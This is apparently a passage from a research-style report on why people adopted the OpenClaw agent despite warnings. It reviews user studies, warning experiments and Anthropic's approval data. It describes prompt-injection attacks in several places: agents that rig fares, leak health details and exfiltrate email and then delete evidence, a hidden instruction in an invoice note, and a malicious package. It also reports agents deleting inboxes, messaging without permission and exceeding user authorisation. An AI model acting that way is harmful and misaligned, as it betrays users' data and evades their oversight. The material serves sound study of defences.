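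The title of Steinberger's talk refers to 4.7 million people, but that figure counts downloads in OpenClaw's busiest week. OpenClaw's *Press*, a list of the project's media coverage, cites a June Fast Company article that put the number of systems running the software at half a million. If both figures are right, there were more than nine downloads that week for every system. The extra downloads could include updates, which OpenClaw was releasing several times a week, automated testing, and downloads by people who tried the software and gave up. The half-million figure probably better reflects the number of installations, though it does not show how many users gave the agent access to an inbox or a bank account.

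### Adoption in China

China seems a useful case because enthusiasm and official warnings appeared at the same time. In March, Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu were competing to offer one-click installation of OpenClaw, according to coverage listed by OpenClaw. People made money by installing it for others or selling computers with it preinstalled. In April, the BBC described students and retirees lining up at Tencent and Baidu for their own agents, which people nicknamed lobsters.

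During the same weeks, the government restricted OpenClaw at state agencies, state-owned companies and banks, citing data leaks and unauthorised deletion. But local governments in several technology and manufacturing centres announced support for businesses built around it. A retiree in the queue could reasonably have concluded that the authorities considered OpenClaw acceptable for personal use, even though they thought it unsuitable for banks.

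The Chinese case therefore does not show that people ignored a clear warning. The restrictions were also orders to institutions, and an employee who obeys one may still think the software is safe. The queues show that interest reached well beyond programmers, but not how many people were still using the agent a month later. Chinese cloud companies could test whether a restriction at work changed private behaviour by comparing how many employees of state banks and private banks used OpenClaw at home before and after March.

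### What users wrote on Reddit

Ma and colleagues studied users' own accounts of OpenClaw, starting with about 1.1 million Reddit posts and comments that mentioned the agent or its earlier names between January 31 and April 26, 2026. A language model first removed those that did not describe the writer's own experience of using the agent or trying to. GPT-5 mini then labelled the rest, and further exclusions left 73,093 posts and comments.

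For each one, the model recorded a value at stake, such as autonomy, affordability or privacy, the part of the agent it concerned, and whether the writer described the value as met. For example, if the agent deleted a file that a user needed, dependability was not met. The model also labelled any consequences for the writer that the text mentioned, and found them in 44,767 posts.

| What the consequence concerned | Posts | Value met |
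|---|---|---|
| Completing tasks | 18,646 | 67.7% |
| Money and computing resources | 6,955 | 34.7% |
| Saving or losing time | 5,332 | 76.1% |
| Effort of supervising the agent | 1,914 | 29.4% |
| Risk exposure | 1,026 | 10.7% |

Posts about costs were almost seven times as common as posts about risk exposure. This makes sense if people mostly write about what happens to them, since every user gets a bill but few notice an attack. The researchers defined risk exposure as harm that a post reported or clearly anticipated, so most posts in this category were bound to describe a value as not met. The low figure of 10.7% therefore does not mean that OpenClaw failed to protect nine users in ten.

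The researchers grouped security, privacy and similar values under the heading "Bounded Reach", meaning limits on what the agent can access. Only 2,425 (about 5%) of the 44,767 posts that mentioned a consequence belonged to this group. That percentage understates users' interest in the subject, because two-thirds of the posts about limiting access mentioned no consequence. Among all 73,093 posts, the share was about 10%.

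Ma and colleagues found that when users described risk, they wrote about the access they had granted, not damage they had suffered. One was "afraid to connect it to my company's data and tools". This is consistent with harm being rare, but also with thefts going unnoticed. The finding rests on a random sample of 20 excerpts out of 719, which one researcher labelled. If 5% of the 719 excerpts had described damage, a sample of 20 would still have included none about a third of the time.

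Other users kept giving their agent more access. One was working on getting it a phone number and a debit card. When the agent failed, users often switched to a different language model or gave the agent easier tasks, but carried on using it.

The labels are reliable for common categories and less reliable for rare ones. Six people checked GPT-5 mini's labels on 400 posts and agreed with 90% to 99% of them, depending on the type of label. But they saw the model's answers before giving their own, which probably raised agreement. The researchers had also used the same 400 posts to develop the categories. When they gave rare categories the same weight as common ones, the model's score for consequences fell to 0.60 out of 1. Risk exposure is one of the rarer categories, so its figures are less reliable than those for completing tasks.

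Some posts may also have been advertisements. Two of the excerpts chosen as typical praise the same hosted service, Run Lobster, with its name written in the same unusual way. One claims that the service cut a weekly workload from eight hours to 45 minutes.

### Reports of security problems

A second study, *Then there's prompt injection, a malicious email,* (Akhond, Khatun and Uddin, 2026), searched specifically for security problems in more than 25,000 posts published between January and July in 13 Reddit communities connected with OpenClaw. Two language models picked out 1,218 candidates, and human reviewers found that 162 of these, less than 1% of all the posts, described a concrete security concern.

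The true share could be higher. To check for missed cases, the researchers read 200 random posts that both models had rejected and found none about security. But a sample of that size could easily contain no such posts even if 1% of the rejected posts were relevant. In that case the models would have missed more than 200 posts, and the share would be closer to 2%, which would still make security a minor topic.

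Akhond and colleagues also studied 180 security issues reported on OpenClaw's GitHub page. Across both sites, the most common weaknesses, 35% of the total, concerned who or what could gain access. One user wrote that the agent had started sending messages on Discord and Instagram without permission. The researchers did not check whether each reported weakness was real.

The replies to the 162 Reddit posts contained 543 separate pieces of security advice. About 27% of these recommended giving the agent less access, 17% recommended isolating it from the rest of the computer, and 10% recommended having a person approve its actions. At least some users understood the danger well enough to explain how to reduce it, though it is unknown whether they followed their own advice. Akhond and colleagues concluded that users were making up for protections that OpenClaw should have included by default.

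### A deleted inbox

The best-known failures were more embarrassing than ruinous. In early 2026 a director at Meta said that OpenClaw had deleted her entire inbox, and she shared screenshots of their conversation. The Times of India covered the story, and Akhond and colleagues cite it as an example of the software's dangers. In another case, covered by news outlets in Taiwan, Singapore and the Netherlands, a student discovered that his agent had created a dating profile for him and was screening possible matches.

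No available evidence shows that either story changed how people used OpenClaw. The number of stars kept rising, but it would have risen even if thousands of users had disconnected their email. Ma and colleagues could use their data to check whether posts about limiting access became more common in the week after the inbox story, but they did not report this comparison. Even an increase would show only that people were talking about access.

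OpenClaw's press list includes the story of Claire Vo, whose calendar was deleted but who went on to run nine agents for family scheduling, sales research and homework help. Her case shows that someone can lose data and still find the agent worthwhile. It does not show that this is typical, because the project has more reason to feature her than someone who uninstalled it.

### The predictions of social amplification theory

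Social amplification theory led to several predictions about agents, which OpenClaw's history can test only loosely.

Favourable information about OpenClaw spread widely, as predicted. Written descriptions had attracted little attention, but interest grew quickly once people could watch the agent at work. *OpenClaw Rise and Fall* describes demonstrations flooding social media, though these may have followed people's interest rather than created it.

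The prediction that technical warnings would lose their detail was less accurate, at least among enthusiasts. One Reddit user counted 14 published vulnerabilities and listed four protective steps for owners. But in February Willison quoted an entrepreneur who promised nontechnical people a "secure" version of OpenClaw without explaining what had been insecure. Willison thought the product looked like vaporware. Nobody has published a survey of how much ordinary users understood.

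One prediction is that stories about named victims spread further than technical advisories. The deleted inbox fits this prediction, but one case cannot confirm it, and Krebs's investigation also became widely known although it did not center on one victim. The prediction's most severe case, a person losing her savings, remains untested because the known cases were much milder.

OpenClaw seems to have spread interest in other companies' agents rather than distrust of them. By May, only three months after Nadella's remark about a virus, Microsoft was testing a desktop product based on OpenClaw, and in June it launched an assistant inspired by OpenClaw. Google and Anthropic were reportedly developing rivals, and Muse passed ten million accounts in the autumn. Companies evidently learned from OpenClaw that people wanted agents. Some customers may still have distrusted agents and stayed away,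 which sales figures would not show.

Finally, enthusiasts might blame failures on the settings while everyone else becomes more worried. The Reddit replies partly fit this pattern, because advice about settings implies that a careful user can control the danger. There is no comparable record of how the general public reacted. Institutions responded strongly, with restrictions in China, a security audit and guidance from six agencies. Concern about OpenClaw therefore seems to have grown more among institutions than among users, but the theory is consistent with either outcome.

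### Other explanations

OpenClaw's early users were unusual, which may explain much of its adoption despite the warnings without any theory of how concern spreads. The software was difficult to install in its first months, which is partly why Willison called its adoption "incredible". Anyone who managed to install it was likely to be skilled, curious and tolerant of faults. Such people might read a warning, decide they could handle the danger, and sometimes be right. One Reddit user who adopted OpenClaw did much of what the specialists recommended by running it on a rented server to keep it away from his files.

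The Reddit studies strengthen this selection effect. Ma and colleagues kept only first-person accounts of using or trying to use the agent, which would usually have excluded anyone who read Krebs's investigation and decided not to install the agent. The posts can therefore show how users thought about risk, but not how many people the warnings deterred. Retirees queuing in China might also have held different views from English-speaking programmers on Reddit.

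Another explanation for adoption is that users benefited from the agent. Ma and colleagues grouped autonomy, welfare and calmness together, and users described these values as met in 77% of the posts about them. Many wrote that they valued the time they saved more than the quality of the agent's work, and that time may have been reason enough to accept the danger. People who gave up on the agent probably posted less often, so the true rate of satisfaction may be lower, but so many users are unlikely to have been wrong about whether it helped them.

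Technical language may have kept some people from understanding the warnings. *Understanding and mitigating the risks of OpenClaw* argues that non-technical users face three barriers in turn: jargon prevents them from recognising the danger, unclear instructions leave them unsure what to do about it, and lack of skill prevents them from doing it. The paper did not measure how many users each barrier affects. It cites an earlier analysis of 435,207 posts by non-experts, who often asked for help with security and privacy and struggled to solve these problems alone.

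This explanation fits newer users better than the first ones, who had to know how to use a command line, so it became more relevant as installation got easier. OpenClaw 2.0, released on August 30, was quicker to set up but did not isolate untrusted code by default. The effort of installing earlier versions had kept out many of the people least able to protect themselves, probably more effectively than any warning.

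People may also have discounted the warnings because of who issued them. Snyk and Cisco sell security products, so they benefit when companies worry about agents. Trail of Bits is paid to look for flaws. The academics who described the three barriers offer their own security tool, Aegis4All. The entrepreneur with the "secure" version hoped to profit from the same fear. Steinberger's complaint about AI-generated reports suggests that some people also wanted credit for finding flaws, whether or not the flaws mattered.

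Security firms sell protection against the dangers they describe, but that does not make their warnings false. Government agencies and the reviewers at Queen's University raised many of the same concerns without selling protection. The maintainer who called OpenClaw too dangerous for beginners had nothing obvious to gain by discouraging them. The project and the companies that profit from installing OpenClaw have their own reasons to play down the danger.

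The Reddit studies did not examine whether users distrusted the warnings for this reason. Users gave each other largely the same advice as the security firms, which suggests that many of them accepted the substance of the warnings. They may have used OpenClaw anyway because they trusted their own precautions, placed a high value on the time saved, or were willing to lose data that someone else would want to protect.

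## Experiments on whether warnings change behaviour

In an experiment, researchers can give similar people different warnings and compare what they do, which OpenClaw's history doesn't allow. Researchers have tested warnings in web browsers and phones for years, and in 2026 several teams tested warnings about AI. Some measured whether people noticed a danger, others measured whether people trusted AI less, and only a few recorded whether anyone refused a risky action.

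### From noticing to acting

A warning protects people only if they notice it, understand it, believe it applies to them, and act on it. *The Transparency Trap* (2026), a paper about AI disclaimers, describes a similar sequence from earlier research. If 80% of the people who reach each of these four steps complete it, only 41% of people will act on the warning.

Suppose a notice tells a user that her AI agent "may be vulnerable to prompt injection". She may close it without reading it, or read it without knowing what prompt injection is. Even if she understands the term, she may think that no attacker would bother with her. And if she accepts that her inbox is exposed, she may still not know which setting to change. Plainer wording would help her understand the warning, but it would not solve the other three problems.

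Protection motivation theory, which the psychologist Ronald Rogers proposed in 1975, holds that people make two judgments when they face a threat. They judge the threat itself by how bad the harm would be, how likely it is to happen to them, and what they gain by carrying on as before. They judge the available precaution by whether it works, whether they can manage it, and what they would have to give up. *Examining University Students' Artificial Intelligence-Generated Content (AIGC) Verification Intention* (2026) uses the theory to study why students check what AI writes for them. A user whose AI agent saves her three hours a week gains a lot by carrying on, so a warning that only describes how bad an attack could be may not change her mind.

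Kim Witte's extended parallel process model, from 1992, predicts that people who see little threat will ignore a warning. Those who see a serious threat will try to reduce the danger if they think they can deal with it. If they doubt that they can, they will try to reduce their fear instead, for example by deciding that the warning is exaggerated. A frightening message may therefore backfire unless it includes something the reader can do. Snyk's remark that OpenClaw was one prompt injection away from disaster offered no such step, but Reddit users advised giving the agent less access.

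People who intend to take a precaution often fail to do so. In 2006 the psychologists Thomas Webb and Paschal Sheeran combined the results of 47 experiments that had changed people's intentions and then measured their behaviour. On average, intentions changed by 0.66 standard deviations and behaviour by 0.36. The average person in the treated groups scored higher than about 75% of the comparison groups on intention, but higher than only about 64% on behaviour. If the same pattern holds for the use of AI agents, an increase in how careful people say they will be should change their behaviour by roughly half as much.

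### Browser warnings and app permissions

Popular opinion and earlier research suggested that people ignore security warnings. To check this, Akhawe and Felt (2013), in *Alice in Warningland*, used data that the Firefox and Chrome browsers collected automatically on more than 25 million warnings. Users continued past only a tenth of Firefox's warnings about malicious software and password-stealing websites, and a quarter of Chrome's. They continued past 33% of Firefox's warnings that a connection to a website might not be secure, and 70% of Chrome's.

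Google later redesigned Chrome's connection warning, using visual cues to steer people towards the safe choice. In a field experiment, the new design raised the share of people who turned back by nearly 30 percentage points. After Google released it to everyone, the share rose from 37% to 62%. The designers also wanted people to understand the warning better, but largely failed. A good design can get people to act safely even if they do not understand the danger, so the four steps are not strictly necessary.

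Warnings about phone apps did much worse. When someone installed an Android app in 2012, the phone displayed a list of permissions, the things the app would be able to do, such as sending text messages that cost money. In *Android Permissions*, Felt, Ha and colleagues surveyed 308 users and observed 25 others in a laboratory. Only 3% of the survey respondents correctly answered all three questions about what permissions meant. Egelman (2012), one of the researchers, reported in a talk that 17% of the people in the laboratory had looked at the permissions while installing an app, and 42% had not known that permissions existed. The 17% is only about four people, but 17.5% of the survey respondents also said they looked at permissions.

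The browser warnings that worked were hard to miss, partly because full-page warnings had replaced messages in a toolbar, as Bitdefender's *Users more aware of browser security warnings study finds* explains. They appeared when the browser had a reason to suspect a particular page, which is rare for most people. They were also easy to heed, since a person who turns back can usually find what she wants on another website.

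Android displayed permissions for every app, even harmless ones, after the user had decided she wanted the app. The only safe response was to give it up. These products differ in too many ways for a comparison to show which feature mattered most, although the Chrome redesign is good evidence for making the safe choice prominent. A request to connect an agent to an inbox resembles an app permission more than a malware warning, because it appears when the user wants the agent, and refusing means giving up the convenience.

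Warnings also fail because people pay less attention to a signal the more often they see it, an effect called habituation. In *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues scanned people's brains while they looked at security warnings. Activity in visual areas dropped sharply the second time people saw a warning and kept falling after that. The drop was much smaller for a warning that changed its appearance each time.

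Any familiar picture takes less effort to recognise, so less brain activity does not prove that people ignored the warning. Vance, Jenkins and colleagues therefore also ran a three-week field experiment with permission warnings, reported in *Tuning out security warnings* (2018). Participants obeyed the warnings much less often by the end, but the decline was considerably slower among those whose warnings varied in appearance. *Paying Attention to Notifications* (BYU Marriott School of Business, 2018) reports that people heeded the varied warnings 20 percent more of the time.

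A user whose agent asks permission before every action could easily see more requests in a day than malware warnings in a year. Changing the design of the requests might help her keep looking at them, but it would not help her tell a harmful request from a harmless one.

### Working with a compromised agent

*Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest experiment on warnings about agents. Its 303 participants, most of whom used AI daily or frequently, worked with agents that an attacker had already compromised. Each participant completed three of nine tasks, such as choosing a job candidate or answering email, without knowing that the experiment was about security.

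All nine agents worked against their users. One added $10 to a rival taxi service's fare so that the attacker's preferred company looked cheaper. Another arranged a medical appointment and then mentioned the user's recent heart surgery in a flight booking. An email agent collected personal details from the inbox, sent them to the attacker, and deleted the evidence. In earlier tests, the attacks succeeded 98.9% of the time with the AI model that Li and colleagues chose.

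Each participant saw one of three warnings: a notice shown once at the start, a small icon and reminder beside every response from the agent, or an alert that interrupted the user when the agent's output was suspicious and stayed until the user acknowledged it. For each task, participants said whether they had noticed anything unusual or questionable. Li and colleagues counted both "yes" and "unsure" as noticing, then checked whether the participant could describe what had gone wrong.

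| Warning | Participants | Noticed something wrong | Technical professionals | Other participants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notice at the start | 183 | 8.6% | 6.8% | 9.6% |
| Reminder beside every response | 60 | 20.0% | 18.4% | 21.5% |
| Interrupting alert | 60 | 25.0% | 22.2% | 26.5% |

Only 24% of the people given the notice at the start noticed it. Participants correctly identified the attack in 2.7% of cases with the notice and 17.2% with the alert. When they noticed something unusual, they correctly identified the attack about a third of the time with the notice and more than two-thirds of the time with the alert. But even with the alert, they reported nothing unusual in three-quarters of cases.

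The alert helped much more with some tasks than with others. The share of people who noticed something wrong rose from 6.3% to 40% for an agent that wrote cover letters and from 9.8% to 50% for one that searched the web, but only from 7.9% to 15% for the travel agent and from 9.3% to 15% for the email agent. Li and colleagues attribute this to the effort of checking. People can spot an odd spelling just by reading a letter, but to discover a false taxi fare they have to look up the real one. This fits protection motivation theory, in which people are less inclined to take a precaution that requires more effort. But only about 20 people did each task with the alert, so 15% is three people, and the tasks also differed in other ways.

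With each of the three warnings, technical professionals noticed slightly fewer attacks than other participants. Li and colleagues call this the "Expert's Paradox" and suggest that experts focus on the quality of an agent's work and assume it is honest. The evidence for a paradox is weak. With the three warnings combined, technical professionals noticed something wrong in about 12% of cases, compared with about 15% for other participants. If the two groups were equally observant, a gap this large would still occur by chance more than one time in five.

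The comparison may also be unfair, because people with relevant expertise were more likely to get the two coding tasks and a medical one, and these may have been harder. Technical professionals did worse than others on the coding tasks, noticing 0% and 9.1% of the attacks compared with 8.1% and 13.5%, but these figures come from even fewer people. A safer conclusion is that technical skill gave no visible protection. Most programmers are not security specialists, so the result is weak evidence of how well the people who warn against agents would have done.

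Some people trusted AI more after seeing the warnings. This was particularly common among those who saw the reminder or the alert but missed the attack. One IT professional said that the alert had "improved my overall sense of safety". *The Transparency Trap* suggests that disclaimers can also raise trust, because people may take an admission of possible error as a sign of honesty. Users can reasonably think that a system is safer with an attack detector than without one, but they may then check less, which makes any attack the detector misses more likely to succeed. However, every participant received some kind of warning, so we do not know how much trust would have risen without one, simply because the agents seemed helpful.

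The paper also gives inconsistent group sizes. In the text, Li and colleagues report that random assignment produced groups of 101, 103 and 99 people, but their results tables give 183, 60 and 60. The overall rate of noticing, 14.1%, matches only the second set, since nearly equal groups would give about 17.8%. Random assignment with equal chances would almost never produce such an uneven split. Perhaps the researchers tested the notice first and added the other warnings later, in which case the groups might have differed in more than the warning they saw. The paper also gives two different p-values, 0.021 and 0.007, for the same comparison of trust.

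If the groups were comparable, the notice at the start was clearly worse than the other two warnings. The evidence that an interruption works better than a constant reminder is much weaker, because the difference between 20% and 25% is nine cases out of 180, which could easily be chance.

No participant worked with an honest agent, so the experiment could not measure false alarms. Someone who answered "unsure" every time would have been scored as noticing every attack. The alert might have made people better at recognising attacks, or only more suspicious of everything. A real alert also depends on software that can detect the attack.

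Li and colleagues conclude that people recognise risky tasks but do not act more safely. Participants rated the attack on a medical agent as very severe (4.33 out of 5), yet noticed something wrong in only 7.3% of cases. But the sample questionnaire in the paper describes the attack before the severity question. If the medical questionnaire did the same, the ratings show what participants thought once they knew about the attack, not what they were aware of while working.

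The researchers did not report how many participants refused to send the letter or book the taxi, so it is unclear how often those who noticed an attack prevented it. More than 90% of those who noticed an attack after seeing the reminder or the alert said they would be more cautious in future, but Webb and Sheeran's results suggest that their behaviour would change less than their intentions.

### Belief, trust and influence

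A talk can change what people believe about AI, but a change in belief doesn't show that they will act differently. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a survey of the audience at a Harvard event about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book Soares co-wrote. Soares gave a short talk, then Kestin questioned him and raised counterarguments. Before and after the event, 89 people estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power if companies developed it largely unimpeded. Their average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%.

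Most people (54) gave the same estimate afterwards, while 29 gave a higher one and six gave a lower one. Nine of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject raised their estimates, but none of the ten self-described experts did. In the message-chain experiments, people who already knew more about a topic also changed their opinions less.

The study had no control group, so it is hard to know how much of the change came from the arguments. People answered just after listening to a speaker who hoped to persuade them, and some may have given the answer they thought he wanted. They had also chosen to attend an event with an alarming title, and few audiences would start with an average estimate of 50%. Participants chose from ranges such as 40–60%, so a person who moved from 59% to 61% would count as moving 20 points. The study measured only beliefs, and the danger it asked about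 was much larger than a stolen bank statement.

Two larger experiments randomly assigned warnings and measured more than people's opinions of AI. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) asked 2,610 people to discuss a real personal conflict with a chatbot instructed to take their side. One group saw no label, and a second saw a banner stating that the chatbot was an AI. A third group's banner said the chatbot might agree with them even when they were wrong, and a fourth group's added that this could harm their relationships and well-being.

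Telling people that the chatbot was an AI had no detectable effect. The two more specific labels made people trust the chatbot slightly less and see it as less objective, but they were still about as sure that they had been in the right and no more willing to apologise or make amends. The experiment was not precise enough to rule out effects of up to about 0.2 standard deviations on how sure people were, but any benefit was small.

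Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, found that a short warning reduced a chatbot's effect on people's political views by about half, or roughly two points on a 100-point scale. In two experiments, 3,208 Americans talked to a chatbot that was trying to change their views. Some first read a warning that AI models can have instructions to persuade people and may present only one side of an issue. The warning did not significantly reduce their trust in AI in general. In the second experiment, some people also learned which side the chatbot would argue for, but this made no detectable difference.

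Ibrahim's labels lowered trust without reducing the chatbot's influence, while Orchinik and Rand's warning reduced influence without lowering trust. Researchers therefore cannot tell whether a warning works just by measuring how much people trust AI.

The results may differ because people can give less weight to a political argument they expect to be one-sided, but find it harder to accept that they may have behaved badly in a quarrel when a chatbot has flattered them about it. This explanation would fit the theories in which people need a response they can manage. But the two experiments used different topics and measures, and neither varied whether the warning suggested a response. A direct test would give some people a warning about agents and others the same warning with instructions for removing a permission, then record who removed it.

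In *Safety Nudges*, Elangovan, Wedgwood and colleagues (2026) compared what people said with what they did in everyday use. They built a browser extension that flagged possible problems in chatbot responses, such as invented facts or flattery. Forty-five frequent users installed it for two weeks. During the first week the extension recorded problems without showing them, and during the second it displayed them.

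After using the tool, 44 of the 45 participants agreed that it had made them more aware of potential harms. Their behaviour in the chat logs changed much less. They asked for sources, checked facts or challenged the chatbot after 8.7% of the flagged responses in the first week and 10.8% in the second, an increase that was not statistically significant. A sample of 45 could have missed a moderate effect, and the logs did not record whether someone had checked a claim on another website.

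Participants reported seeking alternative viewpoints less often in the second week. This may be because they used chatbots for different things that week, but some seem to have left the checking to the extension. One said it made them "feel more comfortable trusting responses that were not flagged". When Elangovan and colleagues tested the extension on 100 conversations, it agreed with human reviewers about whether there was a problem only 75% of the time, so it may not catch enough problems to justify that trust.

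### Refusing an agent's request

Experiments with approval requests come closest to measuring protective action, because participants have to allow or refuse what an agent does. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, asked 113 people from outside the software industry to supervise a simulated agent for a day of errands. Of its 18 actions, 11 were necessary for the errands and seven went beyond them, such as reading the user's bank transactions to help with a travel budget.

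People who had to decide on every action approved 94% of the necessary actions and 40% of the seven unnecessary ones, so they were not approving everything automatically. Among the unnecessary actions, 88% of people let the agent call the airport to confirm a flight, but only 21% let it post publicly that they were travelling. For another group, an AI model approved eight harmless actions and left the other ten to the user. This group approved 46% of the unnecessary actions, so having fewer requests did not make them stricter.

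A third group wrote their own rules in advance for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. They could choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each, and chose "ask" 81% of the time. When the agent asked, they approved 67% of the unnecessary actions, compared with 40% among people who decided on every action. Some of this difference is a selection effect, because the strictest people had chosen "never" and did not see those requests. But even counting the actions that the rules blocked or allowed automatically, 60% of the unnecessary actions went ahead. Perhaps writing the rules made people feel they had already dealt with the risk.

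Yan first assigned people to the three groups at random but later recruited extra participants only for the group that wrote rules, which makes the comparison less reliable. Approving an unnecessary action is also not always a mistake, since a traveller may be glad that her agent suggested $12 of insurance she hadn't asked for. The study was also a simulation, so participants could not lose real money or privacy.

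*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) used agent requests that broke an explicit instruction, so approving them was clearly wrong. In one example, the user tells an agent to send an auditor only the summary totals from some invoices. A hidden instruction in a supplier's note makes the agent copy the full invoices into a file. The agent then asks permission to send the file to the auditor. The request looks harmless because the user has approved the auditor and the file has an ordinary name.

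Eighty volunteers each made 12 decisions, half of them about requests that broke the user's instructions. The researchers divided the volunteers equally among four versions of the approval screen.

| Approval screen | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
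| Exact details, the user's original instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged to show the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

The last screen showed, for example, that the agent had built the attachment from the full invoices, but not that this broke the user's instructions, so people still had to work that out. Compared with the short description, this screen cut unsafe approvals by more than half. Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. Arranging the same facts around the consequence cut unsafe approvals by about eight more percentage points, but with only 20 people per screen, the true effect could have been anything from a 20-point reduction to a four-point increase.

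Half the requests in the experiment were unsafe, whereas a real user might approve hundreds of harmless requests before meeting a bad one. Habituation would probably make her less careful than the volunteers. Suppose an agent makes ten requests a day, one in 1,000 of them is unsafe, and its user behaves as the volunteers did. Over a year, the most informative screen would prevent about one unsafe approval, but it would also take her about 17 more hours to read and lead her to refuse about 210 more legitimate requests. This would be worthwhile if the unsafe request would have emptied her bank account, but not if it would have revealed her shopping list. Showing the detailed screen only for payments and sensitive files would take much less time.

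## Usage records of approval requests, and what they mean for oversight

The volunteers in the approval experiments supervised simulated agents and had nothing to lose. Company records show how people respond to real approval requests. The most detailed come from Anthropic, whose coding agent, Claude Code, edits files and runs commands on a user's computer. These records may be a poor guide to agents like Muse, because programmers can usually test an agent's code before anyone depends on it, whereas an email takes effect as soon as the agent sends it.

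### Approving less and interrupting more

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) compares new and experienced users of Claude Code. People with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops.

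These figures could reflect growing complacency, as when drivers feel safer after each uneventful journey. Anthropic favors another explanation, that users change how they supervise as they gain experience. New users approve each action before it happens, so they rarely need to stop the agent midway. Experienced users let it work and step in when something goes wrong.

The interruptions only partly support Anthropic's view. Users most often interrupted the agent to give it missing technical information or correct it (32%), and next most often because it was slow, stuck or excessive (17%). Danger was not among the five most common reasons, though some of the corrections may have prevented harm. A user who stops the agent because it is slow is evidently watching it, but she might not notice it sending a password to a stranger. Users who approve each action can refuse a bad one instead of interrupting,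 so interruptions could also rise when users stop approving actions one at a time, even if they pay no more attention than before.

Anthropic mentions two other possible causes. Claude Code required manual approval by default at the time, so some people may have taken a while to change the setting. Experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, which need more correction. In addition, people who stay for 750 sessions may have trusted the agent more from the start than those who gave up early.

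According to the security newsletter Resilient Cyber, the records are more nuanced than the claim that nobody reviews anything. The same person can also be complacent about some risks and supervise by exception for others. They might watch closely for bad code but pay no attention to security. To find out whether this happens, researchers need to know how often people catch dangerous actions, and records of auto-approvals and interruptions don't measure that.

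### What a 97% approval rate shows

Claude Code users approved 93% of permission requests, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026). By August the figure was 97%, according to its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic sees these high rates as a sign that many people approve by reflex, though it acknowledges that most requests are probably harmless.

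The approval rate alone cannot show whether users are catching dangerous requests. Suppose 10 of every 10,000 requests are dangerous. A user who refuses all ten, along with 290 harmless requests because she wants the job done differently, has an approval rate of 97%. So does a user who approves all ten and refuses 300 harmless requests for the same reason. Someone who refused only the ten dangerous requests would approve 99.9%, so a higher rate can even reflect better judgment. An approval rate of 97% would prove that people had approved dangerous requests only if more than 3% of requests were dangerous.

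The increase from 93% to 97% is just as hard to interpret, because people may have become less attentive or the agent may have made fewer requests worth refusing. The rate also leaves out every action users had already exempted from review. By June, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let certain commands run without approval, and 25% of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off.

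Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents for whole tasks, compared with 3% of single actions. This suggests that users read the plans, but it does not show that they are good at spotting danger in them, since rejecting a plan often just means preferring another approach.

### A test with dangerous commands

To measure whether people catch dangerous requests, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company. They did coding work in an environment built for the study, and knew they were being evaluated but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, one permission request displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the research company recorded whether the tester approved it. The dangerous command did not run even if the tester approved it.

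The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. An automated check that Anthropic calls auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reports that auto mode blocked 800 commands that testers approved and allowed six that they refused.

| | Tester refused | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto mode blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Auto mode allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
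| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

Combining the testers' reviews with auto mode would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than auto mode alone. The testers caught about 5% of the commands that auto mode missed, compared with 15% of those it blocked.

Testers also refused dangerous commands less often later in a session, about 17% of the time early on and about 5% after 50 or more requests, as one would expect from habituation. However, each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two rates come from different people. Unless the research company chose at random when to show the command, the testers who had already answered 50 requests may have been the ones who worked fastest.

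Real users might be more careful than the testers, who had no files of their own to lose and were paid to do a job. But the testers may also have been more careful than usual because they knew about the evaluation. They would have had to do several times better to match auto mode, so these doubts are more about the size of the gap than its direction.

A fair comparison must also count the harmless commands that each check blocks, because a check that blocked every command would catch every dangerous one. Anthropic does not report how many harmless commands auto mode would have blocked in the testers' sessions. In an earlier evaluation, auto mode blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by the company's employees. It also missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what its user authorised. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

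Anthropic published the test to justify a change to its product. From August 14, auto mode replaced manual approval as the default for new sessions on several plans, and *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) describes later versions that start in auto mode on every plan. Anthropic benefits if customers can leave its agent working for hours. But in March it had also written that auto mode was "arguably a regression" for people who review every action carefully.

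Anthropic's data from real use is weaker evidence than its experiment. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose the mode themselves, so the two groups may have been doing different work. The safety systems might also flag more harmless sessions in auto mode, which would lower that mode's percentage without making it safer.

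### Outside assessments of auto mode

Willison, the programmer who had also written about OpenClaw, responded the day after the announcement. He accepted that asking people to click "OK" every few steps does not keep them safe, but pointed out that auto mode still missed 11% of the dangerous commands. His main worry was prompt injection. A malicious software package could tell the agent to download a helper program before running tests, and the helper could steal the user's data. Each step looks like normal programming, and he did not see how any version of auto mode could prevent such an attack. He wanted more independent confirmation, and preferred to run agents without access to data or tools that could cause harm.

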